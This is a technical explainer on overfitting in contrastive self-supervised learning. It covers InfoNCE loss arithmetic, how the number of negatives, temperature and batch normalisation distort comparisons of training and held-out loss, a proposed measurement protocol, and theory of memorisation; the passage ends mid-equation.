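# Overfitting in contrastive self-supervised learning and the loss on held-out data

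## Contrastive training and three meanings of overfitting

Contrastive self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a vector (a list of numbers). Training adjusts the network to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar vectors for different photographs. The goal is to obtain vectors that are useful for other tasks, such as sorting images by content or searching a collection for similar items.

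A model overfits when it fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. When a classifier trained on labels overfits, its error on the training examples keeps falling while its error on new examples starts to rise. Contrastive self-supervised learning uses no labels, and researchers have used "overfitting" there to mean at least three different things.

### One batch of SimCLR

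*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called SimCLR. Each training step starts with a random batch of images, 4,096 by default. The training program makes two *views*, or randomly altered versions, of each image by taking a random crop, resizing it, distorting the colours and sometimes blurring the result. This gives 8,192 views. Two views of the same image form a *positive pair*.

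Every view then passes through the *encoder*, the network that users keep after training. The standard encoder is a ResNet-50, a common image network that outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the *projection head*, then reduces this vector to 128 numbers. The program computes the cosine similarity between the projected vectors of every pair of views. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

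The task is then to pick out each view's partner from the rest of the batch. For any one view (the *anchor*), the other 8,191 views include exactly one partner, the second view of the same image. The other 8,190 are *negatives*, views of different images. The loss falls as the anchor's similarity to its partner increases relative to its similarity to the negatives. Each view serves as the anchor once, and an optimiser adjusts the encoder and the projection head together to reduce the average loss. This repeats for each batch, and one pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*. Chen and colleagues trained for up to 3,200 epochs.

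The formula for one anchor with k negatives is the *InfoNCE loss*:

$$
\ell = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/\tau\right) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_j^{-})/\tau\right)}
$$

Here z is the projected vector of the anchor, z⁺ is that of its partner, and z₁⁻ to z_k⁻ are those of the k negatives. The function sim is cosine similarity, exp is the exponential function, and log is the natural logarithm. The *temperature* τ (tau) is a positive number that divides every similarity. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of picking the partner, so the loss is the cross-entropy of that pick. The logarithm splits the loss into an alignment term, which depends only on the positive pair, and a denominator term, which depends on all the candidates.

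Suppose an anchor has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 with three negatives. At a temperature of 0.5, the fraction is 0.65 and the loss is 0.43. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities give a fraction above 0.998 and a loss of about 0.001, because a low temperature magnifies differences. An encoder that gave every candidate the same similarity would have a loss of log(k + 1), which is 1.39 with three negatives and 9.01 with 8,190. A loss value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the temperature and the number of negatives.

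*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the name InfoNCE and described the loss as the cross-entropy of classifying the positive correctly. Whiteley (2026) points out in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* that the original loss had no temperature parameter. Later work added it.

Two other common methods are MoCo and CLIP. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) presents MoCo, which takes its negatives from a stored queue of vectors from earlier batches. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produces these vectors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents CLIP, which pairs each image with its caption as a positive and uses one encoder for images and another for text. Its training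 data included 400 million images from the internet.

After training SimCLR, users remove the projection head. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier did more than ten percentage points better on the encoder's output than on the head's. They conjecture that the head discards information, such as colour, which the random alterations make useless for matching but which a later task may need. Because the loss is computed from the head's output, it only indirectly measures the quality of the encoder output that users work with.

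### Members, held-out data and downstream tasks

An example is a *member* of an encoder's training set if the encoder trained on it, and a *non-member* otherwise. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) defines the terms this way for contrastive encoders. The same photograph can be a member for one encoder and a non-member for another. *Held-out data* are non-members that the experimenters set aside for testing before training begins, ideally drawn at random from the same source as the training set.

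A *downstream task* is any task the trained encoder is later used for, such as classifying images, detecting objects, or labelling which pixels belong to which object (segmentation). The usual quick test of an encoder is a *linear probe*, in which the experimenter freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier on its output with labelled examples, and reports the accuracy on test images. *Fine-tuning* also updates the encoder's weights on the new task. The same encoder can do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other.

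### Three things that go by one name

Radford and colleagues wrote that with a dataset as large as CLIP's, overfitting is "not a major concern". Liu and colleagues built a test for whether an image was in an encoder's training set, attributed the test's success to overfitting, and reported that it worked on CLIP. Both statements can be true, because "overfitting" can refer to a gap between training and held-out loss, to the memorisation of particular examples, or to a fall in downstream performance.

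The *generalisation gap* is the contrastive loss on held-out data minus the loss on training data, with both measured in the same way. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) defines InfoNCE in a population form, which averages over everything the data source could produce, and an empirical form, which averages over the examples at hand. For an encoder fixed before the data are drawn, the two forms differ only by chance. This no longer holds after training, because the encoder's weights have been fitted to these particular examples. Held-out loss estimates the population form.

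Held-out loss can keep improving even as the gap between it and training loss grows. If training loss falls from 5.0 to 3.0 while held-out loss falls from 5.0 to 3.5, the gap is 0.5, but the encoder has still become better at matching views it was not trained on. In *Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?*, Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024) looked for a stronger sign of overfitting, a held-out loss that falls and then rises.

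*Memorisation* is a change in how an encoder treats an example, caused by that example's presence in the training set. An encoder may give nearly identical vectors for two views of a training photograph simply because the photograph is easy, or because the training set holds many like it. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, therefore compare encoders that trained on an example with encoders that did not, and count only the difference as memorisation. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, also distinguish memorisation from correlation. If a crop showing only water leads to the guess "some waterbird", the encoder may have learned what tends to appear with water. If the crop leads to the black swan in that very photograph, but does not with a second encoder that never saw the photograph,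 memorisation is the better explanation.

*Downstream decline* is a fall in performance on a downstream task as training continues. Measuring it requires neither the contrastive loss nor a comparison of members with non-members.

An imaginary archive of a million bird photographs shows how each of these can occur without the other two.

The archive's curator holds out the photographs from one week in March, nearly all of them of gulls on the same beach. In a batch of these, the negatives look much like the anchor, so the multiple-choice question is harder and the loss is 2.6, compared with 2.0 on the training photographs. A second encoder, trained on a different archive with none of these photographs, has the same two losses. The gap therefore comes from the choice of week, not from memorization of individual photographs. Species recognition keeps improving until the end of training.

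If the curator had held out photographs at random, both sets would come from the same source, and an average gap too large for chance would imply that training on the photographs lowered the loss on them. This would be an effect of membership in the strict sense, but it might be spread so thinly over a million photographs that no test could identify a single one as memorised. A gap alone is therefore weak evidence about particular examples.

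Now suppose that forty photographs show birds unlike any others in the archive. An encoder whose training data included them matches their views with a loss of 4.0, while one whose training data did not has a loss of 6.0. The first encoder has strongly memorised the forty photographs, but this lowers the training loss averaged over the million by only 0.00008, too little to notice on a loss curve, and the accuracy of species recognition does not change.

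Real experiments come close to this case on downstream tests. Meehan and colleagues report that memorisation can keep worsening while linear probes show no sign of increased overfitting. Wang and colleagues saw memorisation keep rising long after training loss and downstream accuracy had levelled off, but they plotted that curve for a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image and uses no contrastive loss.

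To illustrate downstream decline, suppose each photographer's camera leaves a faint colour cast that survives the random alterations. Late in training, the encoder starts to rely more on the cast and less on the shape of the beak. This helps it match views of new photographs as much as views of the training photographs, so the loss falls equally on both. Leaving any one photograph out of training would change nothing. But species recognition accuracy drops from 70% to 64%.

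Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts occur. When they altered images in only one way at a time, the network could identify positive pairs almost perfectly, but the linear probe still performed poorly. They suspect that with cropping alone the network can match images by colour, since two crops of one image usually share their colours. Temperature also affects the two measures differently. At 0.05 their network picked the right partner 90.5% of the time and the probe reached 59.7%, whereas at 0.1 the figures were 87.8% and 64.4%. These comparisons are between differently trained encoders, not between early and late stages of one run, but they show that an encoder can be better at matching and less useful afterwards.

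The decline within single runs is well documented, but the terminology is confusing. In *Revisiting the Critical Factors of Augmentation-Invariant Representation Learning*, Huang, Kong and Zhang (2022) trained an improved MoCo and BYOL, which uses no negatives, for 300 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images. They tested a saved copy every 50 epochs. Results on every downstream task levelled off or fell after a time, but when they compared shorter and longer runs, the accuracy of linear classification on ImageNet itself kept rising. They call this overfitting to the training task, based on the downstream curves, and suspect that it is caused by the schedule that shrinks the optimiser's steps towards zero.

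Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, found a similar pattern across sixteen contrastive and non-contrastive methods. Late in training, segmentation got worse while image classification got better. They argue that overfitting is not the cause, because when they trained and evaluated one non-contrastive method, DINO, on the same dataset, segmentation still fell by 4.0 points from its best. That result rules out a mismatch between datasets. It is less direct evidence about memorisation, which would have to be tested by comparing images used in training with images that were not. For MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo, they propose instead that the vectors for small patches of an image collapse into fewer dimensions, which makes the patches harder to tell apart.

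Whether performance declines can depend on the test. *SLIP* (2021) adds self-supervision on images to CLIP's training. In one of its large models, the linear probe was slightly worse after 100 epochs than after 25. The same model improved under fine-tuning and in zero-shot classification, where it matches images to the written names of classes without any labelled examples, so *SLIP* declines to call the drop "simple overfitting". Chen and colleagues found that linear probes on ImageNet kept improving with runs of up to 3,200 epochs.

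The pattern also occurs outside images and with other kinds of pretraining loss. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), a study of models for brain-wave recordings, one model's training loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 between epochs 29 and 49, while its accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. These figures don't show whether the loss on held-out recordings was rising or still falling.

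## Measuring the contrastive loss on held-out data

Subtracting the loss that the training program logs on members from a separately computed held-out loss often gives a misleading measure of the generalisation gap. The two losses tend to be computed with different numbers of negatives, different random alterations and different settings of the network, and the InfoNCE loss is sensitive to all of these.

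### The positive appears in both terms

Let s⁺ be the anchor's similarity to its partner, and s₁ to s_k its similarities to the k negatives. The loss is minus the logarithm of a fraction, which equals the logarithm of the bottom minus the logarithm of the top. The top is exp(s⁺/τ), and its logarithm is simply s⁺/τ. This gives

$$
\ell = \underbrace{-\frac{s^{+}}{\tau}}_{\text{alignment term}} + \underbrace{\log\Big(e^{s^{+}/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/\tau}\Big)}_{\text{denominator term}}
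$$

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, used this split to argue that minimising the loss pulls positive pairs together and spreads the vectors of different examples evenly over a sphere. s⁺ appears in both the alignment term and the denominator term, so the denominator term does not measure only the negatives. Rabin and colleagues, who tracked the two terms over a long SimCLR run, call the denominator term the "negative similarity", although their sum includes the positive.

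Suppose an encoder's contrastive loss uses a temperature of 0.1 and 511 negatives, each with similarity 0 to the anchor. Each negative then adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. Suppose also that two views of a training image have a similarity of 0.9, while two views of a held-out image have a similarity of 0.6.

For members, the alignment term is −9. The positive adds e⁹, or about 8,103, to the sum, so the denominator term is log(8,614) = 9.061 and the loss is 0.061. For held-out images, the alignment term is −6. The positive adds e⁶, or about 403, so the denominator term is log(914) = 6.818 and the loss is 0.818.

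The alignment term is therefore 3.0 worse on held-out images, but the loss is only 0.76 worse because the denominator term is 2.24 lower. That term is lower only because the positive contributes less to the sum. The encoder has not separated the negatives any better, since their similarities are 0 in both cases. A plot of the two terms should also include the logarithm of the sum over the negatives alone. Here that is 6.24 for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the positive pairs.

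*Decoupled Contrastive Learning* (2021) proposes a training loss that leaves the positive out of the denominator, to speed up learning with small batches. In the example, this loss would be −2.76 on members and 0.24 on held-out images, a gap of the full 3.0. The gradient of the ordinary loss contains a factor equal to one minus the probability of picking the partner, so it shrinks as the partner becomes easier to pick out. It is 0.06 for the members above and 0.56 for the held-out images. This factor also makes the ordinary loss a poor measure of similarity once an encoder does well. If the members' similarity rose from 0.9 to 1, the alignment term would improve by 1.0 and the ordinary loss by only 0.04.

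### The number of negatives

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s⁺/τ) gives an equivalent formula:

$$
\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{(s_j - s^{+})/\tau}\Big)
$$

Each extra negative adds a positive amount to the sum, so the loss rises with k even if the encoder does not change. The table below uses the similarities and temperature from the example and varies only k. The largest k, 65,536, is the number of negatives that Wang and Isola cite for MoCo.

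| Negatives (k) | Loss, members | Loss, held-out | Gap | Members, minus log k | Held-out, minus log k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0018 | 0.037 | 0.035 | −2.71 | −2.67 |
| 511 | 0.061 | 0.818 | 0.757 | −6.18 | −5.42 |
| 2,047 | 0.225 | 1.804 | 1.579 | −7.40 | −5.82 |
| 65,536 | 2.207 | 5.096 | 2.890 | −8.88 | −5.99 |
| Limit | – | – | 3.0 | −9 | −6 |

The loss on members is about 120 times higher with 2,047 negatives than with 15. The gap in loss between members and held-out data also depends on the number of negatives. With 15 negatives, the encoder picks the right partner almost every time in both groups, so even a large difference in similarity produces a gap of only 0.035. A small gap measured with few negatives is therefore weak evidence against overfitting.

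The same ceiling appears when researchers use InfoNCE to estimate mutual information, which is how much one view reveals about the other. The estimate is a lower bound equal to log(k + 1) minus the loss, where k is the number of negatives. The loss cannot go below zero, so the estimate cannot exceed log(k + 1). *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) therefore describes the batch size as a "hard ceiling" on what the bound can certify. With 15 negatives the ceiling is 2.77, and the example encoder reaches 2.77 on training images and 2.74 on held-out images.

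*Shape* (Mounmo, Chien and Mitrovic, 2026) shows how large the effect of k may be in practice. Mounmo and colleagues trained a network on 58,069 three-dimensional designs of industrial parts and held out 2,983 more. Each of their eight processors handled 16 designs at a time and did not share vectors with the others, so each anchor had 15 negatives. The training loss fell from 0.67 in the first epoch to 0.003 by epoch 15. At the end of training, the held-out loss, measured with 2,048 candidates, was 0.146, or 48 times the training loss. Mounmo and colleagues call this ratio "an artifact of measurement rather than overfitting".

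Their explanation is plausible. When the sum in the formula is small, the loss is nearly proportional to the number of negatives, which rose by a factor of about 136. If every training design were equally easy, a loss of 0.003 with 15 negatives would become about 0.34 with 2,047. This is more than twice the held-out loss they measured, so the added negatives could account for the whole ratio between the two losses. But if a few hard designs produce most of the training loss, the average would rise much less, because the loss on a hard example grows only with the logarithm of the number of negatives. With the number of negatives held equal, the published figures are therefore compatible with either no gap between training and held-out loss or a substantial one.

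Scoring the training designs with the final network and 2,047 negatives, as Mounmo and colleagues scored the held-out ones, would settle the matter. A training loss close to 0.146 would confirm their explanation. If it were 0.02, the remaining 0.126 would be a real gap. They also cite the network's 98.1% accuracy in matching held-out designs to their altered copies among 2,048 candidates. This is good evidence that the vectors work on new designs, but it does not measure the gap because there is no comparable figure for training designs.

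### Subtracting log k

An obvious repair is to subtract log k from each loss. Wang and Isola proved that, as k grows, the loss minus log k approaches a limit. The limit is the average alignment term plus a term that depends only on how similar the anchors are to random negatives. The positive drops out of this second term, because it is one candidate among infinitely many. Wang and Isola showed that the distance to the limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, and Whiteley improved this to 1/k. (Whiteley's bound on the generalisation gap is a separate result.)

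For members in the example, the limit is −9, but the loss minus log k is −2.71 with 15 negatives and −7.40 with 2,047. Suppose an experimenter computed the training loss with 15 negatives and the held-out loss with 2,047, and the encoder treated both groups alike, with similarities of 0.9. The encoder would appear to do worse on held-out images by 0.22 if the losses were uncorrected, and better by 4.69 if they were "corrected". Applied to Shape, the correction gives −2.71 for training and −7.48 for held-out designs, which would mean that the network does far better on designs it has never seen.

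The correction fails because of the 1 inside the logarithm, which comes from the positive. Subtracting log k divides everything inside the logarithm by k:

$$
\ell - \log k = \log\Big(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{(s_j - s^{+})/\tau}\Big)
$$

For members in the example, the average over negatives is e⁻⁹, or about 1/8,103. With 15 negatives, 1/k is 540 times larger, so the result is almost exactly −log 15 and would barely change if the encoder got better or worse. The encoder's similarities dominate the result only when k is well above 8,103. At a temperature of 0.05, that figure would rise to about 66 million for the same similarities.

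Whiteley's result does not rule this out. One side of the bound is log(1 + e^(2/τ)/k). The 1/k rate is correct, but the constant e^(2/τ) is about 485 million at a temperature of 0.1. Whiteley also analyses the loss without the positive in its denominator, and constructs a case where exponential dependence on 1/τ remains even for large k. Using the same k for both losses is simpler, since log k then cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

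### Images, views, temperature and negatives

Held-out data is hard to choose when a collection contains near-copies, such as photographs taken in a burst. Krzakala, Melo and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *MSAlign* for mass spectra, which chemists use to identify molecules. A dataset may contain several spectra of the same molecule, so a random split can put one in the training set and another in the held-out set. Because the held-out spectrum is then not really new, the gap between training and held-out loss comes out too small. Stricter splits can make the gap too large. Krzakala and colleagues measured the distance between the training and test distributions, scaled so that a random split equals 1. With one set of encoders, the distance was 4.4 when the two sets had to contain different molecules, and 15.9 when the molecules also had to differ substantially in structure. A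 gap measured on the strictest split would therefore mix the effect of training with the difficulty of unfamiliar chemistry.

The random alterations must also match between training and held-out data. Evaluation scripts often switch them off. If the two views of a held-out image are identical, their similarity is 1, and with 511 negatives the loss in the example falls to 0.023. This is lower than the members' loss of 0.061, so the encoder appears to do better on held-out images than on members. Smaller mismatches are harder to spot. Mounmo and colleagues mask parts of the input at random during training but not during validation. They mention this to explain a different loss, in which the network reconstructs the missing parts. But if the contrastive loss is also computed on masked inputs during training, the held-out task is easier and the measured gap is too small.

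Temperature affects both the difference and the ratio between the training and held-out losses. With 511 negatives, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the example losses from 0.061 and 0.818 to 4.45 and 5.04. The difference shrinks from 0.76 to 0.59, while the ratio drops from 13 to 1.13. Ratios such as Shape's 48 are especially unreliable, because a training loss close to zero can produce a large ratio even when the difference is small. Some methods also adjust the temperature during training, so the experimenter should use the value saved with the encoder for both training and held-out data.

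The negatives may be training images or held-out images. Scoring a held-out image against MoCo's queue, for example, compares it with negatives from the training set, whereas a batch of held-out images contains only new ones. Training may have separated the training images from one another more effectively than it separates new images. If the similarity of each negative in the example rises from 0 to 0.1 while the positive pair stays at 0.9, the loss rises from 0.061 to 0.158.

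The right choice of negatives depends on the question. To estimate the generalisation gap, the negatives should come from the training set for training images and from the held-out set for held-out images, because this compares the loss that training minimised with the same loss on fresh data. To find out whether the difference comes from the anchors and their positives, both groups should preferably have the same negatives, drawn from a further set of held-out images. Running both versions takes little compute.

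The loss depends on the difficulty of the negatives as well as their number. Krzakala and colleagues point out that molecules in a random batch are usually easy to tell apart, for instance by mass, so they use molecules of almost the same mass as negatives in training. A loss computed with these harder negatives would not be comparable with one computed on random batches, even for the same k.

Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, used a fixed test rather than a matched one to evaluate retrieval models, which match search queries to documents. They scored every model against 256 passages drawn at random from the whole collection, leaving out known correct answers. This makes the scores of different models comparable, but it does not give a generalisation gap, because one family of models trained against deliberately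 difficult passages as well as random ones. To measure the gap, they would have to run the same test on the training queries.

### Batch normalisation

Many image encoders, including the standard ResNet-50, contain *batch normalisation* layers. During training, each layer computes the mean and variance of its inputs over the current batch and uses them to rescale every example, so the vector for one image depends on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode, the layer instead uses averages stored during training, so an image's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

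In contrastive training, this dependence can reveal which views are partners. Kaiming He and colleagues noticed this while developing MoCo. They trained on several processors, each of which normalised its own share of the batch. Both views of an image went to the same processor, so the same group of images affected the rescaling of both. They suggest that the network used each group's statistics as a "signature" to identify which group held the partner. The network could then find the partner without learning much about the images.

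In He and colleagues' training curves, accuracy at picking the partner quickly rose above 99.9%, while the accuracy of a simple ImageNet classifier based on the encoder's vectors soon dropped. They call this "obvious overfitting to the pretext task" of matching views. To prevent it, they shuffled the images between processors before computing the partners' vectors and then restored the order, so that the two views of an image were normalised with different groups. Chen and colleagues dealt with the same leak in SimCLR by computing the mean and variance over all processors together. *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) replaces the batch statistics with running averages in the slowly updated copy of the encoder that methods such as MoCo use.

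In this kind of overfitting, the network learns to exploit how the program arranges batches, and it need not memorise any training image. The trick should work on new images that arrive in the same arrangement, so a held-out loss computed in training mode could look excellent. Evaluation mode removes the signature, so the loss would rise on both held-out and training images. An experimenter who compares the logged training loss with a held-out loss from evaluation mode would see a large gap and might blame memorisation.

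*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) demonstrates the effect with an ordinary image classifier. Every training batch contained exactly two images from each of 16 classes, so the network could use one image as a clue to the label of another. The classifier did well on validation images when the batches followed the same pattern and the network used batch statistics. With the same weights, it showed what the paper describes as signs of "severe overfitting" when the batches were random or the statistics came from the whole training population.

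Evaluation mode can also distort the loss, because the stored averages can lag behind the weights. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports losses up to 186 times higher in evaluation mode than in training mode, though for a model that predicts how a scene will change, not a contrastive encoder. The mismatch vanished at a checkpoint where the learning rate was so low that the weights had practically stopped changing. At the other checkpoints, recomputing the averages over 100 to 200 training batches, with the weights fixed, restored agreement between the two modes.

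Encoders without batch normalisation avoid both problems. Shape's transformer, for instance, normalises each example separately, so batch statistics are unlikely to have caused its ratio of 48. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, still makes the two modes differ in any encoder that uses it.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Before training, remove near-copies and draw the held-out set at random from what remains. If checkpoints are to be chosen by their held-out loss, set aside a separate group of images for that choice. Otherwise the reported loss will be slightly too good.

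2. Save the projection head along with the encoder, as well as the temperature and, for MoCo, the slowly updated copy. Without the head, nobody can recompute the loss that training minimised.

3. Freeze the weights and score equally large random samples of members and held-out images. Do not use the logged training loss, which averages over weights that were still changing.

4. If the network has batch normalisation, recompute its stored averages on training batches. Then score both groups in evaluation mode with the same averages.

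5. Use the same k, temperature and random alterations for both groups, with fresh views for members too. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* offers a workable format: for each frozen encoder, its evaluation bank consists of 32 batches of 256 images, which gives every anchor 510 negatives. Choose k large enough that neither loss is close to zero, and repeat the measurement with a second value.

6. Repeat the scoring with new views and new negatives, and average the results. *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses* (2021) did this 25 times for its test losses, at the batch size used in training. To estimate the uncertainty, resample whole images, since anchors in one batch share their negatives and their losses are not independent.

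7. Report both losses and their difference, along with the average positive similarity and the logarithm of the sum over negatives alone. Then give both groups the same held-out negatives and measure again.

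## Why memorising examples lowers the contrastive loss

The gap between training and held-out loss comes from the task itself. An ordinary classifier compares an image's vector with one weight vector per class and turns the scores into probabilities, using the same exponential fraction as InfoNCE. In contrastive training, the partner's vector replaces the correct class's weights, and the negatives' vectors replace the others. Every training image is therefore its own class, and its altered copies are the only examples of that class. In *Chaos is a Ladder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the contrastive task as telling each image apart from all others, whereas classification groups images of the same kind.

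The contrastive loss does not directly reward the encoder for grouping images of the same kind of object. Two photographs of gulls are negatives for each other, just as a gull and a lorry are, and the loss falls if the encoder moves the two gulls' representations apart. Each image is in effect its own class, and a million such classes tell the encoder no more about bird species than random labels would. The encoder can tell the images apart, and so lower the loss, by memorising something about each one.

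### An encoder that looks up its answers

In the extreme case, the encoder works like a look-up table. It recognises any view of a training image and returns a vector stored for that image. The stored vectors have nothing to do with what the images show, and each is at right angles to all the others. Two views of a member then have a similarity of 1, and every negative has a similarity of 0. At a temperature of 0.1 with 511 negatives, the loss on members is

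$$
\log\left(1 + 511\,e^{-10}\right) \approx 0.02
$$

The encoder returns the same default vector for any view of an unseen image. All 512 candidates are then equally similar to the anchor, so the loss is log 512 = 6.24, the same as for random guessing.

SimCLR's projected vectors have 128 dimensions, so at most 128 of them can be at exact right angles to each other. But random directions work almost as well. Their similarities scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, which raises the loss on members only to about 0.03. This figure doesn't depend on the size of the training set, because the loss compares each anchor with only 511 negatives at a time.

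Real encoders are far from this extreme. Two crops of an unseen beach photograph share sand, light and often the same objects, so a network that responds to colour and texture gives them similar vectors without having memorised anything. Even a similarity of 0.3 between the crops, with a similarity of 0 to the negatives, reduces the loss from 6.24 to 3.27.

The network also applies the same convolutional filters to every image instead of storing a separate entry for each, so an update that improves one image's match also shifts the vectors of the others. Over an epoch, thousands of images may strengthen a filter that detects feathers, while a filter that helps match only one image gets updates in its favour only from that image.

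Fresh augmentations make photographs even harder to memorise. Over 3,200 epochs, SimCLR trains on 6,400 views of each photograph, almost all of them different. To memorise the photograph, it must learn to group all these views together.

An encoder can still lower its loss by memorising images, and the reduction is largest for images whose two views its general features match poorly. If general features already give the two views a similarity of 0.9, memorising the image lowers the loss by only 0.04, compared with 3.25 if the similarity is 0.3.

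### When views of different images overlap

Augmentation can also link different images. Wang and colleagues point out that aggressive cropping can turn photographs of two different cars into nearly identical pictures of a wheel. The encoder can give that wheel only one vector, so if it aligns all views of each car, both cars must end up with the wheel's vector.

Wang and colleagues call two images connected if some alteration of one is identical to some alteration of the other, and they draw a graph with an edge between every connected pair. If chains of edges link all the images of cars, perfect alignment puts them all at the same point, even though the training used no labels.

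Without shared views, the vectors need not reflect the images' content. Wang and colleagues prove that an encoder can minimise the loss by aligning every positive pair and scattering the images evenly but at random over the sphere, as the look-up table does. With enough images, a classifier trained on these vectors does hardly better than guessing. They also prove an upper bound on the loss of a simple classifier that uses the average vector of each class. Apart from a constant, the bound is the sum of the contrastive loss, a term for the spread of vectors within each class, and an error that shrinks as the number of negatives grows. A low contrastive loss therefore guarantees good classification only if images of the same class lie close together.

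To see how overlap changes the best arrangement, suppose a million training images include 1,000 cars, and one in ten views of each car shows a wheel that could belong to any of them. The embeddings of all other images are at right angles to those of the cars. The temperature is again 0.1 and there are 511 negatives.

| Arrangement of the cars | Average loss on cars |
|---|---|
| Each car has its own direction, and the wheel has another | 1.14 |
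| All cars and the wheel share one point | 0.34 |
| Each car has similarity 0.8 to the wheel and 0.64 to other cars | 0.10 |

Encoding wheels and other car views in separate directions raises the loss because 18% of positive pairs match a wheel with some other view of the same car. Mapping all car views to a single point avoids this, but about 40% of anchors have another car among their negatives, and the encoder then cannot tell the two apart. The loss is lower than in either case when the cars form a cluster in which each vector has a shared part and a part specific to that car. The shared part should carry over to a new car with similar wheels. The specific part may come from general features, such as paint colour, or from memorisation.

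Stronger augmentation creates more overlap, but not all of it is useful. In *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) extend the argument to encoders that align views imperfectly, and warn that very strong augmentation also makes views of different classes overlap. For instance, a tiny crop of blue sky could come from a photograph of a gull or an aeroplane.

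The theory's weak point is that it requires two views to be equal. Crops of two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, so strictly speaking the graph has hardly any edges, and a flexible enough network could still store every image separately. Overlap leads to grouping only if the network treats similar crops, such as those of two wheels, alike. Whether it does depends on its structure and training, which the graph doesn't include.

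### What a small network learns with and without augmentation

*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) analyses the training of a network with one hidden layer. Each input is the sum of a signal and noise. The signal combines a few patterns from a fixed dictionary, and each pattern recurs in many inputs. The noise is random, differs from input to input and is much larger overall than the signal.

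Without augmentation, the two views of an input are identical, so the network can lower the loss by encoding anything that distinguishes that input from the others. The noise distinguishes it best, because it is large and nearly orthogonal to the noise in any other input. Wen and Li prove that the loss approaches zero while the network's output for an input points in almost the same direction as its output for the noise alone. A linear model trained on these outputs fails at tasks that depend on the signal, no matter how many labelled examples it has.

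Wen and Li use a random mask as their augmentation, so that one view keeps a random half of the input's coordinates and the other keeps the rest. The noise in one half carries no information about the noise in the other, so it no longer helps to match the views. Each dictionary pattern spreads over many coordinates and therefore appears in both halves. Wen and Li prove that the neurons then learn to respond to dictionary patterns and that the noise almost disappears from the output. They call this "feature decoupling".

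Wen and Li also trained larger networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Without augmentation, the features looked meaningless. Cropping alone produced some meaningful features, but mixtures of colours remained. Adding colour distortion brought out edges and shapes. This fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion that a network can match crops by colour.

But we can learn little about memorisation from the theory, because memorisation requires repeated training on a finite set of inputs, and Wen and Li's network trains on fresh inputs at every step. Without augmentation, the network's loss is low on new inputs too, because it has learned to identify any input by its noise. The generalisation gap is therefore close to zero, even though the vectors are useless for the downstream tasks.

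### Signal learning against noise memorisation

Huang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning*, analyse training on a fixed set of n examples. Each example has two parts of d numbers each. The first part is the signal yμ, where μ is a fixed vector and the hidden label y is either +1 or −1. The second part is a random noise vector ξᵢ, specific to example i, whose entries have standard deviation σ. The example's other view has the same signal and nearly the same noise, ξᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is small.

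The encoder is a single layer of m neurons. A neuron multiplies each part of the input by its weights w and adds up the products. It outputs the result if this is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adds only multiples of μ and of the noise vectors to the starting weights, so after t steps

$$
w^{(t)} = w^{(0)} + \gamma^{(t)}\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^{(t)}\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}
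$$

The coefficient γ measures how much of the signal the neuron has learned, and ρᵢ measures how much it has memorised of example i's noise. Both start at zero. Each training step changes them as follows:

$$
\gamma^{(t+1)} = \gamma^{(t)} + \frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2}{nm\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,a_i\Big[(1-p_i)\,h(y_i\mu) - \sum_{j} p_{ij}\,h(y_j\mu)\Big]
$$

$$
\rho_i^{(t+1)} = \rho_i^{(t)} + \frac{\eta\|\xi_i\|^2}{nm\tau}\,b_i\Big[(1-p_i)\,h(\xi_i+\varepsilon_i) - \sum_{j} p_{ij}\,h(\xi_j)\Big]
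$$

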